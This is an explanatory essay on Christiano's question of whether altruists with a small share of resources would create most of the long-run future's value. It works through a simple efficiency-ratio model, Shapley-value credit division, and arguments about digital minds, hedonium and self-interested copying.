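# Whether altruism creates most of the value of the long-run future, even with a small share of resources

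## Two explanations of why the future might be good

The long-run future could last billions of years and include nearly all the people who will ever live. Philosophers and economists have asked how good it is likely to be, and why. One answer is that self-interested people who are free to trade and make agreements will build a world that is good to live in. Another is that the good will come from altruists, people who want the world to go well for everyone and use their money, votes or other influence to that end. Both could be partly right. The dispute is over how much of the good each would account for, and whether a small group of altruists could create most of it.

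### The two pictures and the 1% claim

*Why might the future be good?* (2013), a post on Paul Christiano's blog Rational Altruist, gives two explanations. In the first, the people who make decisions have lives that matter morally, and they bargain with one another to get what is best for themselves. Christiano's own values roughly match what those people want in aggregate, so he would expect the result to be rich and valuable by his standards as well as theirs. In the second, some future people hold altruistic values broadly like his and use their influence to create such a world deliberately.

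Economic history offers some support for the first explanation. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that very few people have ever set out to enrich the whole world. Yet the world is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago, because two parties who each want wealth can both gain by cooperating. Adam Smith made the same observation about the butcher, the brewer and the baker, who supply our dinner out of regard for their own interest. If what is good for each person lines up closely enough with what is good overall, this mechanism might lead to an excellent future that nobody aimed at. The essay concludes that the two probably do not line up closely enough. Wanting a good life for oneself is no reason to create additional good lives for others. People might even create beings with poor lives, such as digital servants, because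 those beings are useful to them.

Christiano thought the relative importance of the two pictures depended on how prominent altruism will be in the future and how efficiently altruistic resources create value compared with selfish ones. Even if altruists hold only 10% or 1% of a society's influence, they should, by their own standard, do at least as much good with their share as any other group would, since they could behave as the others do. This argument doesn't show that they would do much more good. But Christiano suspected that altruistic preferences create many times more value than self-interest, or than other preferences that have little to do with the good. He concluded that they would account for most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources, which requires each unit of altruistic spending to produce more than 99 times as much value as a unit of other spending.

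Christiano offered this as a suspicion. He called his answer to the question about efficiency "mostly vague hand-waving", and he did not calculate the 1%. Nor was it a forecast of the altruists' share, since he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present, partly because he thought that patient people gain influence over time. He used the figure to show that he thought the gap in efficiency was large enough for altruism to create most of the value even if he were badly wrong about its spread.

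The disagreement came up again eleven years later, in a debate about AI systems that do not share human preferences. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), argued that people who succeed in building AI systems that do share their preferences will mostly use them to increase their own consumption. Whether those systems are conscious would then depend mainly on what is cheapest to produce, and hardly at all on moral concern. One reply bluntly restated Christiano's second picture, saying that the vast majority of moral value will come from people trying to produce it and very little will arise incidentally from economic production. Another took Barnett to mean that the main source of value would be the minds of the AI workers who make the goods. Barnett first agreed that this was roughly his view, but later withdrew his agreement, saying that he found the idea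 plausible but had no strong opinion on it and had not meant his argument to depend on it.

This possibility is still worth considering because it fits neither of Christiano's explanations well. A worker's happiness could be a by-product of someone else's shopping, even if the worker is not a party to the trade and the shopper does not care about the worker's welfare.

### Why the question concerns the very long run

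Christiano asked what conditions most future people will live in, and he expected most of them to live very far from now. Brauner and Grosse-Holz start from a similar thought in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. If most of the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) lies in the billions of years to come, altruists should plausibly concentrate on improving that period.

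In the present economy, the two explanations are hard to tell apart. People spend most of their resources on their own needs and those of their families, and an altruist would also want a society that meets those needs well. Advanced technology could separate the two explanations, first by giving people more resources to spend. In *No Easy Eutopia*, which precedes *Convergence and Compromise* in the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) judge that if humanity survives, widespread settlement of other star systems is feasible and even likely. During the early period of settlement, humanity would capture essentially all the resources it will ever be able to reach. They add that this period could be years or decades away if AI drives explosive industrial growth.

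Technology may also change who there is to benefit. Digital minds, beings that run on computers instead of biological brains, may come to far outnumber biological people. Their makers would decide how many of them exist, how long they run and what they can enjoy. A society might treat them as property, the way it treats software now, or give them full rights, including the vote. Nobody today has such direct control over the size and character of the human population, and the makers' choices could affect far more beings than any decision about their own living standards.

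Forethought also expects that, after AI systems match or exceed human abilities, the people who make society's decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Each would need only a tiny fraction of that wealth for their own food, shelter and comfort, and the rest would go to whatever other purposes they had.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical society of a million people, each of whom owns a distant galaxy and has to decide what to do with it. The owners will never visit, and little of what happens there can affect them, so most of the benefit they can get from the decision is moral or ideological. An owner could still act out of self-interest by filling her galaxy with simulated copies of herself, each of whom she cares about, or she could fill it with civilisations of happy, flourishing strangers. Her choice depends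 on her preferences rather than her material needs, which is why the long-run question depends so heavily on what kinds of preferences people will have.

### Three kinds of preference

Self-interested preferences are about a person's own life, possessions or status, or about copies of that person. Someone who wants to own more and more galaxies just to collect them has a self-interested preference, even though galaxies beyond the first few could not make her more comfortable.

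Someone with altruistic preferences wants to make the world good for everyone affected, and wants this for its own sake rather than for her own benefit. The owner who gives her galaxy over to flourishing strangers is acting on such a preference.

Ideological preferences are unselfish preferences for a particular vision of the world, rather than for whatever is best. For example, an environmentalist has an ideological preference if they want most of the reachable universe to remain a nature preserve forever, regardless of what anyone might discover about the value of the lives it could have supported.

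One person can hold all three kinds of preference, and most people hold at least the first two. Christiano's claim therefore depends less on the number of altruists than on the fraction of all resources that altruistic preferences direct. A billionaire who spends a tenth of her fortune on strangers adds more to that fraction than a poor person who spends everything on them.

Altruism is hard to distinguish from ideology, since people with a vision of the world usually believe that the vision is good. The philosophical distinction between *de re* and *de dicto* motivation helps. Forethought explains it with the case of Alice, who wants to do what is best. If her motivation is *de re* ("of the thing itself"), she wants to do some particular thing, such as helping the poor or fighting racism, and happens to believe that it is best. She would carry on as before if she learned that something else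 was better. If her motivation is *de dicto* ("of what is said"), she would change course, because she is moved partly by the aim of doing what is best, whatever that is. This aim also gives her a reason to find out what is best, which she would lack if her motivation were *de re*.

The same test applies to the environmentalist. If good evidence that another use of the galaxies was better would change her mind, she wanted the nature preserve as a means to an open-ended aim; otherwise, the preserve itself was her aim. Some people may fall in between, willing to reflect on their values but only within limits that protect their starting beliefs. Forethought compares them to politicians, who choose advisers that broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken.

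How large the altruistic share looks depends a good deal on where one sets this bar. Christiano's second picture requires only people whose altruistic values are broadly similar to his own. Someone who helps strangers *de re*, and never wonders whether she should be doing something else, could qualify. *Convergence and Compromise* uses a stricter standard, whether people will be moved by the good *de dicto*, and expresses doubt that many people today meet it. People seldom act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality and keen to learn more. They mostly want more of the things they already like, including their own power. The looser standard is good enough as long as what people already want for others remains close to what is best. It is less safe in a future full of unfamiliar choices, because a person devoted to helping the poor, for example, has no particular motive to ask whether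 a digital mind can suffer.

### Value by whose standard

People with different standards of value can disagree about how much of the same future's value came from altruists. Christiano explicitly used his own values, which he described as roughly aggregative, meaning that he thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. He expected a similar analysis to hold for other aggregative values. He accepted that it might fail for people who think productive beings are generally morally valuable, since on their view economic competition alone would fill the universe with value. He knew several people who held this view, and found it hard to sympathise with their ethics.

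"Most of the value" also assumes that value comes in amounts. Moorhouse and MacAskill define this precisely using gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. Many moral theories can rank such gambles, including some that do not judge actions solely by their consequences, but the 1% claim has no clear meaning under some reasonable theories that cannot rank them.

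Christiano's standard is close to the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it, so adding happy lives makes it better. Rival views include critical-level views, which count a life as a gain only to the extent that its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, and variable-value views, which combine the total with the average. The total view gives great weight to scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to live as they like, with war over and nature restored. This is the sort of world to expect on the first picture. Someone who mainly wants people to be able to live the lives they choose would consider it about as good as the future could be. On the total view, its contented inhabitants might be missing most of the possible value without noticing, because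 a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a future within one solar system.

### What each picture recommends today

Christiano raised the question because he thought the answer should affect what people do now. Someone who takes the first picture seriously has reason to keep society running smoothly and to help people understand what really makes them happy. On this picture, it matters that government is effective, that markets are efficient, and that externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who had no part in it, are managed. Supporters of the second picture would focus on what people in the future will value. They would try to influence those values, strengthen the position of people who share their own, and equip altruists to start their projects.

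Many of Christiano's disagreements about specific issues seemed to him to come down to this one, yet he rarely saw anyone discuss it seriously. When people did, the discussion tended to become a contest between political ideologies. When a reader asked why he considered only reasons the future might be good, and not everything that might happen, he compared himself to someone who wants to increase economic growth and starts by asking what mainly drives it. If a person's ability to influence an outcome depends on how much each force contributes to it, then it makes sense to look first for ways to contribute to the largest forces.

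He believed the second picture, but his main practical concern was that the future should proceed without disruptions, which seems to fit the first picture better. He took this position because he expected altruism to gain influence in any case. He still thought it worthwhile to make altruism spread faster, chiefly because this seemed a good way to reduce the chance of disruption. He wrote that if he had thought altruism unlikely to win out, he would have been concerned with changing that.

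## When a small share of resources produces most of the value

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano named two factors, the prominence of altruism and the efficiency of altruistic spending, but did not combine them in a formula. The model below reconstructs his reasoning as a formula and shows how large the gap in efficiency has to be for his claim to hold.

### The dominance condition

Suppose that altruistic preferences direct a fraction *a* of all resources. This fraction is the altruistic share. Altruists produce *k* units of value with each unit of resources they spend, and everyone else produces one. The number *k* is the efficiency ratio. If society has one unit of resources altogether, altruists produce *ak* and the others produce 1 − *a*, so the altruists' part of the total value is

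*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*)

It exceeds half when *ak* is greater than 1 − *a*, or equivalently when

*k* > (1 − *a*) / *a*

This inequality is the dominance condition. Its right-hand side is the number of units other people hold for each unit altruists hold. If other people hold 99 times as much as altruists, a unit held by altruists has to produce more than 99 times as much value as a unit held by other people.

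With 1% of the resources, altruists who are ten times as efficient as everyone else (*k* = 10) produce only 9% of the value. They produce half at *k* = 99 and 91% at *k* = 1,000. With 10% of the resources, they produce half at *k* = 9. The table gives their share of the value for more cases.

| Altruistic share | *k* = 10 | *k* = 99 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
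| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

When the altruistic share is small, dividing it by ten has about the same effect as dividing *k* by ten, so the fraction of value that altruists produce depends roughly on the product of the two. Someone might reasonably put the share anywhere between 0.1% and 50%, a 500-fold range, but guesses about *k* can differ by far more. If *k* were a million, altruists with a millionth of the resources would still produce half of the value.

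Christiano observed that altruists could always do what other people do. So by the altruists' own standard, and unless they make mistakes, *k* is at least 1, and their share of the value is at least as large as their share of the resources. To argue for a *k* of 99, he needed further reasons, mainly that self-interested people have little motive to create large, happy populations.

Nobody knows what *k* is, and averaging over guesses can mislead. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that *k* is 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is 10. The average is 1,009, so altruists with 1% of the resources account for 91% of the expected value. Yet there is a 90% chance that they will produce only 9% of the actual value. The claim that altruists account for most of the expected value is therefore easier to defend than the claim that they will probably produce most of the actual value, because it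 requires only a modest chance that *k* is very large.

The model treats everyone who isn't an altruist as one group, although people with ideological preferences may produce far more or far less value than self-interested people do. It also assumes that altruists agree about what is good and that nobody's spending does harm. Finally, it keeps *k* fixed however many resources altruists have, but if they take the best opportunities first, their next unit of resources will do less good than their average unit.

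### Three meanings of "most of the value"

The claim that altruists produce most of the value could refer to their share of the total, how much would be lost without them, or how much the world would gain if they had slightly more resources. If altruists hold 1% of the resources and *k* is 1,000, they produce 10 units of value and everyone else produces 0.99, so the altruists' share of the total is 91%.

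How much value would be lost without the altruists depends on what happens to their resources. If the resources go unused, the total falls to 0.99. If other people take them over, it falls to 1. The difference is trivial in this example, but it matters when *k* is low. Altruists with 10% of the resources and a *k* of 1 produce a tenth of the value, but nothing would be lost if other people took over those resources. A takeover eliminates more than half of the value only if *k* exceeds 1 + 1/*a*. This is slightly stricter than the dominance condition. *k* must exceed 101 instead of 99 when the share is 1%, and 11 instead of 9 when it is 10%.

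Moving another 1% of all resources to altruists raises the total from 10.99 to 20.98. Making all self-interested spending 10% more efficient raises it by 0.099, or less than 1%. Self-interested spending would have to become about eleven times as efficient to match the transfer.

This comparison is a little unfair, because the transfer doubles what altruists have, while a 10% improvement is modest. But if altruists' resources also grow by only 10%, from 1% of the total to 1.1%, the value still rises by about 9%, ten times the gain from the improvement in self-interested spending. We can't tell from the model which change would be harder to bring about.

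Someone choosing what to work on today can usually make only a small difference to the long-run future, so the gain from a small change is the most useful of the three quantities. In the model, the group that contributes the most value is often the best one to enlarge, as Christiano supposed, but enlarging a group that contributes less can sometimes add more.

Suppose *k* is only 10 and altruists hold 1% of the resources. They produce only 9% of the value, but each unit of resources that moves to them produces ten times as much as before. Moving another 1% to them raises the total by about 8%, and making self-interested spending 10% more efficient raises it by about 9%. Because these gains are similar, a person who could bring about the transfer more easily should do that, even though self-interested spending produces about ten times as much value in total.

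Suppose altruists already hold 90% of the resources and *k* is 1,000. They produce practically all of the value, but moving another 1% of all resources to them raises the total value by only about 1%. Raising the chance that civilisation survives from 80% to 81% would increase the expected value slightly more, so Christiano's emphasis on preventing disruption makes sense when the altruists' share is that large. If they held only 1%, the same transfer would raise the value by 91%, while the improvement in the chance of survival would still add only a little over 1%.

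People have long made a similar mistake in genetics, confusing the size of a contribution with the effect of a change. The heritability of a trait is the proportion of its variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) criticised people who took high heritability to mean that changing the environment would do little. A trait can have a heritability of 1, the highest possible, and a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely. If it could not, he pointed out, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable. Similarly, finding that altruists produce 91% of the value under present arrangements would not show that new arrangements among self-interested people could achieve little.

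The efficiency ratio also bears on how much altruists should focus on existential risks, which threaten humanity with extinction or the permanent loss of its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a principle, called Maxipok, that altruists who care equally about all periods of time should focus solely on reducing these risks. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this would make sense if likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless. It also argues that even if the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, that isn't enough to justify expecting such a split.

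In the model, when *k* is 1,000, the future is worth about 11 if altruists hold 1% of the resources, 101 if they hold 10%, and 500 if they hold half. A high *k* makes these futures very unequal, but they divide into two kinds only if one also thinks altruists will end up with nearly everything or nearly nothing. If intermediate shares are likely, increasing the altruistic share could improve the future a great deal without changing the chance that humanity survives.

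### When altruists depend on everyone else

The model adds together the output of the two groups as if each worked alone. But altruists may depend on self-interest to sustain the economy and keep the peace. Charity donors mostly earn their money by supplying things that other people want for themselves, and it is hard to build a flourishing civilisation in the middle of a war. If altruists could do little without these conditions, it seems odd to give them all the credit for what they achieve.

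Lewontin illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man only makes mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense as a measure of who did more. He argues that when causes interact in this way, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of the result each one produced.

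In an extreme case, altruists could achieve nothing without the self-interested economy, though that economy could manage without them. With a 1% share and a *k* of 1,000, removing the altruists' contribution would destroy 91% of the value, and removing the self-interested economy would destroy all of it. Each group is responsible for most of the value in the sense that most of it would be lost without that group, and the two losses add up to nearly twice the total.

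In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) discusses an example of this double counting, which he credits to Rohin Shah. Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that produces 15 units of value only if both donate. Each can claim to have made a difference of 15, although the total is 15 rather than 30. If they gave to two separate projects instead, each would make a difference of 10, for a total of 20. Donors who wanted to maximise their own difference would therefore choose the shared project, even though it produces 5 fewer units of value.

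The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids the double counting. It credits each participant with the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Alice and Bob each get credit for 7.5 units. In the extreme case above, altruists add nothing if they join first and 10 if they join second, an average of 5. The self-interested group adds 0.99 if it joins first and 10.99 if it joins second, an average of 5.99. The altruists' share of the total value drops from 91% to about 45%. With this degree of dependence, their share would stay below half however large *k* became, because the two groups split the value of altruistic spending equally and the self-interested group also gets credit for the value of its own spending.

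The altruists' 45% share depends on using the Shapley value, which is one reasonable rule for dividing credit. Other rules would give different answers. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that altruists produce most of the total, because that claim requires a way to divide value that the groups produced together. The objection doesn't refute the claim about what would be lost without altruists, but that loss no longer distinguishes them, since even more would be lost without everyone else.

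The claim about the gain from giving altruists slightly more holds up best. If self-interested people control 98% of the resources instead of 99%, the economy will probably still work and peace will probably hold. The transfer then raises the total to 20.98, as before. The claim could fail if the method of transfer damaged what altruists depend on, for example if they seized the resources by force and started a conflict.

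Because altruists depend on the wider society, improving it is worth more than the simple model implies. Making self-interested spending 10% more efficient adds less than 1% to total value only if the benefits don't reach altruists. If better markets or government make everyone 10% richer, including altruists, total value rises by 10%, and nearly all of the gain comes from what altruists do with their extra resources. A war that ended civilisation would also destroy what altruists contribute. Someone who accepts Christiano's second picture can therefore have good reason to work on the institutions central to the first.

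It is less clear how much altruists will depend on self-interest in the far future. An altruist can still run a business or defend her property, and Christiano expected altruists to pursue resources much as selfish people do. An altruist who owned one of the distant galaxies in Forethought's example would need her neighbours to leave her alone, but might need little else from them.

### Altruistic influence and a good future

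The 1% claim is separate from Christiano's prediction that altruism will spread, because the model takes the altruistic share as an input and does not predict it. If altruists held more than half of the resources, they would meet the dominance condition even with a *k* of 1, and an argument about efficiency would hardly be needed. The 1% claim is interesting because it applies when altruists are a small minority. Evidence that more ruthless groups will outcompete altruists would lower the expected altruistic share and so raise the *k* required for dominance, but it would not show what *k* is.

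The claim also doesn't imply that the future will be good. A group can produce most of the value because everyone else produces very little. If self-interested people filled nearly all of the universe with machines that feel nothing, one small colony of happy people might account for almost all of its value.

Forethought calls a future "mostly-great" if it achieves most of the value it could have achieved. If the best possible future is one in which all resources go to altruistic purposes, it is worth 1,000 when *k* is 1,000. A future in which altruists hold 1% of the resources is worth 10.99, about 1.1% of that, even though they produce 91% of its value. Altruists produce most of the actual value once they hold more than about 0.1% of the resources, but the future is mostly-great only when they hold almost 50% or more.

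With a low *k* the reverse can happen. If *k* were 1.5, a society with no altruists would still achieve two-thirds of the best possible value. A large efficiency ratio makes a small group of altruists more important, but it also means that more of the possible value is lost because the group is small.

Christiano's expectations were much more hopeful than the 1% case. He thought that if people bargained successfully, a future based on humanity's long-term interests would be worse than one based on his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not by a factor of 1,000. In the model, with a 1% altruistic share and a *k* of 1,000, the future is worse by a factor of 91. Reducing that factor to 10 would require an altruistic share of about 10%, or some way for people with different values to get more from the same resources by cooperating.

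## How much more value altruistic spending could produce

Christiano gave two reasons for suspecting that altruists would get far more value than other people out of the same resources. He argued that self-interested people might build a world that suits them, but would be unlikely to create as many new people as they could or to use resources efficiently to support later generations. He regards large populations as a huge source of value, so he would consider this a great loss. He also argued that self-interested people have little reason to make sure that new generations have the traits that lead to happy lives. They might devote almost all their resources to automation that experiences nothing, or create minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

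He thought people could avoid such outcomes only by coordinating, unless a law of nature made productive people happy, which he considered implausible.

### Numbers of lives and well-being per unit

We can make these reasons more precise by splitting *k* into two factors. Let *f* be the fraction of their resources that self-interested people use to support minds capable of well-being, and *w* the well-being they get from each unit used in this way. Each unit they control then produces *fw* on average. If *F* and *W* are the same quantities for altruists, the efficiency ratio is

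*k* = (*F* / *f*) × (*W* / *w*)

In a made-up example, an owner uses a hundredth of a star's energy for her own life and leaves the rest idle. An altruist with an identical star uses all of its energy to run minds, and gets ten times as much well-being from each unit of energy as the owner does from the units she uses. The altruist's star therefore produces 100 × 10 times as much well-being, so *k* is 1,000.

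Smaller advantages would sometimes be enough. If the altruist's minds were no better off per unit than the owner, *k* would be 100, just above the 99 that altruists with 1% of the resources need. A tenfold advantage in each factor would also make *k* 100. But if the owner used her whole star and got as much from every unit as she got from the first hundredth, *k* would be only 10. The altruist would also have to spend energy on construction, repairs and defence. If these took half of her energy, her advantage would be half as large.

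In the example, the idle energy counts against the owner because she controls it. If she owned only the hundredth she used, *k* would again be 10. Altruists could then claim the rest of the star, increasing their share of the resources.

### What the published figures compare

Some of the largest published claims are about what advanced technology could do with energy. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, starts from an observation in Bostrom's paper on astronomical waste that the Sun gives out several orders of magnitude more energy than goes into life on Earth. Only part of the energy that goes into life is used by animal nervous systems, and very efficient computers might run a simulated nervous system on far less energy than the real one needs.

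Shulman then imagines hardware running whatever software produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium. He thinks human and animal life would be negligible by comparison. Even computers designed for other tasks would seem orders of magnitude less important. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, so if self-interested people used their computers for other tasks, the difference in well-being could raise *k* above 99 even without the difference in numbers.

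His comparison assumes that pleasure is what matters and that computers can feel it. It also counts only the energy or computation used. In a reply, Knutsson points out that this leaves out the resources and difficulty involved in producing the optimised hardware and its software. The resources spent on design might not matter much to someone who planned to make trillions of copies, but she would still have to build hardware in every star system she used.

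In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) list nine ways in which digital minds could surpass humans in turning resources into well-being. Some concern the cost of living, since a digital mind needs no physical housing and doesn't age or fall ill. Others concern the limits that evolution placed on enjoyment. Hunger regulates the pleasure we take in food, and boredom dulls most pleasures that we repeat. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances to reproduce, and no single meal matters as much. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains and leave out parts of the brain that contribute little to awareness. Much of the human cortex, for example, processes high-resolution vision, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as everyone else.

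Shulman and Bostrom give few numbers. In one hypothetical example, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life per unit of energy. They don't present this as an estimate. Counting it as a 120-fold gain in well-being also requires assuming that a year is worth as much to one of these minds as to a human.

They also expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions of times faster with enough hardware. But *k* shouldn't be multiplied by this speedup. They cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice as much hardware, up to speeds well beyond the human range. A mind that lived through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would therefore need roughly a thousand times the hardware, and each unit of hardware would support about as much life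 as before. Their best-known proposal, which gives 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans, doesn't help to estimate *k* either, because a total utilitarian would lose at most 0.01% of the possible value, however inefficiently humans used their share.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's paper seems to confuse the efficiency of each mind with the number of minds. Shulman and Bostrom set out to describe individuals who are better than any human at turning resources into their own well-being, but the first item on their list is that digital minds can reproduce quickly and come to outnumber us. On the total view, it doesn't matter whether a unit of energy produces a given amount of well-being in one mind or in many. But the distinction matters for estimating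 *k*, because fast copying only helps an owner fill her hardware sooner and doesn't increase the well-being that each unit of hardware yields.

These figures don't estimate *k*, because they compare digital minds with biological humans, or hedonium with other uses of computers, whereas *k* compares altruists with self-interested people who have the same technology. A self-interested person could also become a digital mind, cut her cost of living and increase her capacity for pleasure. The technical possibilities therefore support a high *k* only if self-interested people would leave most of them unused.

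Moorhouse and MacAskill make a more general argument in an essay collected in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They think a few uses of resources are probably far better than almost all the others, just as a few people hold much of the world's wealth and a few scientific papers receive many of the citations. They suspect that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value. As direct evidence, they cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that human experiences vary a good deal in intensity, but a factor of two is far less than 99, and the survey did not measure how many resources it took to produce the experiences.

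Scale could produce larger differences. MacAskill and Moorhouse count 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect, so on a view like Christiano's, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible. That could make *k* enormous, but only if self-interested people took the other galaxies and did nothing with them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a toy model of how a future that goes well in most respects could still lose most of its value. The model multiplies several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each of which takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages a half, so with *N* factors the expected value of the product is 1/2ᴺ. If we apply this to spending, and assume that self-interested people score at random while altruists get every factor right, then *k* is 2ᴺ, which is 32 with five factors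 and 128 with seven. But *k* halves with each factor on which altruists do no better than chance. It would also be lower because self-interested people care about their own happiness and freedom, so they would do better than chance on some factors.

### How far the analogy with wealth goes

The analogy between growing rich and making the future good depends on trade that benefits both sides. Adam Smith's baker serves customers who can pay her, but people who don't exist yet can't pay anyone to create them. So a market could give existing people superb lives without giving anyone a reason to create more people, except where the new people would be useful.

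Forethought also doubts that people would be as good at finding well-being as they have been at finding wealth, because what is ultimately good for a person may be less obvious than what money is good for. Even if pleasure is all that matters to someone's well-being, she might refuse to turn herself into a machine for producing it, which Forethought says could be reasonable. The best experiences might also be so alien that no human could have them, just as a bat can't understand what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People would then have no self-interested reason to create these experiences, since only some other kind of being could have them. Forethought also questions whether self-interest is the best source of wealth, since creatures that worked for the wealth of the whole world, as termites work for their colony, might eventually produce much more.

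But self-interest could still lead people to create enormous numbers of new minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that owners could keep building hardware for digital workers as long as the workers' output covered the cost. The population might grow until natural resources ran short and wages fell to the cost of running a worker. This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument about numbers, because almost all resources might then support minds even if nobody wanted to create lives for their own sake.

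His argument would then depend on whether the workers were happy. Owners might find it profitable to erase outdated minds and replace them with newer versions, so many workers could have very short lives. As Barnett suggested, whether they were conscious might depend on what was cheapest to produce. But an owner might prefer servants who enjoy serving her, and Forethought accepts that designers could make digital minds that genuinely do. It suggests that their servitude might still be bad, but someone who counted only pleasure would have to count theirs in full. If the workers were a tenth as well off per unit of resources as the minds that altruists would create, *k* would be 10, which is far too low for the 1% claim, while if they were a thousandth as well off, *k* would be 1,000.

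Forethought aims to show that self-interest alone probably wouldn't lead to a mostly-great future. The 1% claim requires a much larger gap between what altruistic and self-interested spending produce. If a unit of resources produced 5% as much value in self-interested hands as in altruistic hands, a self-interested world would be far from mostly-great. But *k* would be only 20, and altruists with 1% of the resources would produce about 17% of the value. One can therefore accept all of Forethought's arguments against the analogy with wealth and still reject Christiano's claim.

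### Goods that people want as means

People might also produce a lot of value as a by-product of other projects. Whatever they want, they will probably need knowledge and impressive feats of engineering to get it. They are also likely to spread life and complex systems, and to satisfy their own preferences and those of the beings they create. If any of these things is good in itself, the future will contain a lot of it, whether or not anyone cares about doing good. Forethought thinks this could make the future very good in absolute terms.

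People who want something as a means usually want less of it than people who want it for its own sake. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because being well-read is useful to him. Alice will probably end up with far more books, including many that she never reads. Similarly, an owner who needs a scientific discovery to run her galaxy has no reason to pursue other discoveries that are useless to her, whereas an altruist who valued knowledge for its own sake would pursue those too.

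The size of the gap depends on which good we consider. It could be vast if satisfying preferences is good in itself. Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give digital minds preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. An altruist who thought any satisfied preference made a life better could create huge numbers of these minds, while a self-interested owner would mostly satisfy her own preferences. If complex systems are good in themselves, the gap could be small, because self-interested people might cover every planet they reached with complicated machinery anyway.

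Forethought adds that the most valuable goods may be ones nobody needs as a means to something else, and that some useful things may be bad in themselves. It doesn't estimate how much useful things and good things overlap. By-products are therefore a weak reason to expect the best future, but they could make *k* much lower. If they gave self-interested spending just 2% of the value of altruistic spending, *k* would be at most 50.

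### Owners who copy themselves

Some self-interested people might use all their resources. Forethought gives the example of someone who values having 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as having 1,000. If she owned a galaxy, she would use all of it to support happy copies of herself. On the total view, these copies would add as much value as the same number of equally happy strangers.

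The altruist's remaining advantage would be that she could choose any design of mind. The self-interested owner needs her copies to stay similar enough to her that she still cares about them, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity. The copies might have to keep her sharp eyesight, which uses computing power, and many of the human limits on pleasure. If this made the altruist's minds ten times better off per unit of resources, *k* would be 10. For the 1% claim to hold, *k* would have to be about 100. It could be that high if human-like minds are as inefficient compared with hedonium as Shulman thinks. But he also suggests that people who want pleasure for themselves might turn into hedonium, or create copies that do, in which case the altruist might have no advantage.

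Even a minority of such owners could greatly reduce *k*. Suppose the altruist produces 10 units of value from each unit of resources, and 90% of self-interested resources belong to people like the owner of the idle star, who produce 0.01. The other 10% belong to people who fill their stars with copies half as well off as the altruist's minds, and so produce 5. Self-interested people then produce an average of about 0.51 per unit of resources, and *k* falls from 1,000 to about 20. If some self-interested people put their resources to the very best use, for whatever reason, altruists can produce most of the value only if they control more resources than those people do.

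Nobody can make a copy of herself yet, so we can't observe how many people would want to. Wanting copies is a strange kind of self-interest, because the original person doesn't feel her copies' happiness. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the same person running twice. Someone who believed that a copy was herself would have an ordinary selfish reason to make it happy, while someone who wanted copies out of vanity might care only about having many. Christiano contrasted his own wish to fill the universe with happy people with a rival's wish to fill it with copies of himself, and his example doesn't imply that the copies would be happy.

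A digital person who didn't want copies could spend more on herself by running faster. At first, she would gain subjective years of life almost in proportion to the hardware she added, but each further gain would take more hardware as she approached the limits of technology. She could probably use far more resources than a biological person, though perhaps not a whole galaxy's worth.

Shulman also mentions that even quite weak benevolence might lead people to produce enough hedonium to make the future good. This wouldn't lower *k*, because resources that people spend out of benevolence count towards the altruistic share, even if those people are otherwise mostly selfish.

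### If good experiences reveal their own goodness

Self-interested people might do better still if they could recognise the best experiences simply by having them. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette defends a theory on which they could. She argues that we learn what it means for something to be good in itself by feeling pleasure, since we can't describe the feeling accurately without calling it good or positive. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected to such definitions because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be an open question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" can also mean useful, or good all things considered. She thinks it would be incoherent to say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way.

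Forethought considers a similar theory, on which people who have good experiences become more likely to believe those experiences are good. If this theory is true, self-interested people might all come to seek the same highly valuable kind of experience. On the total view, the world they built for themselves might then be close to the best possible. Forethought thinks this theory and the total view both have some merit, but that nobody should be confident of either.

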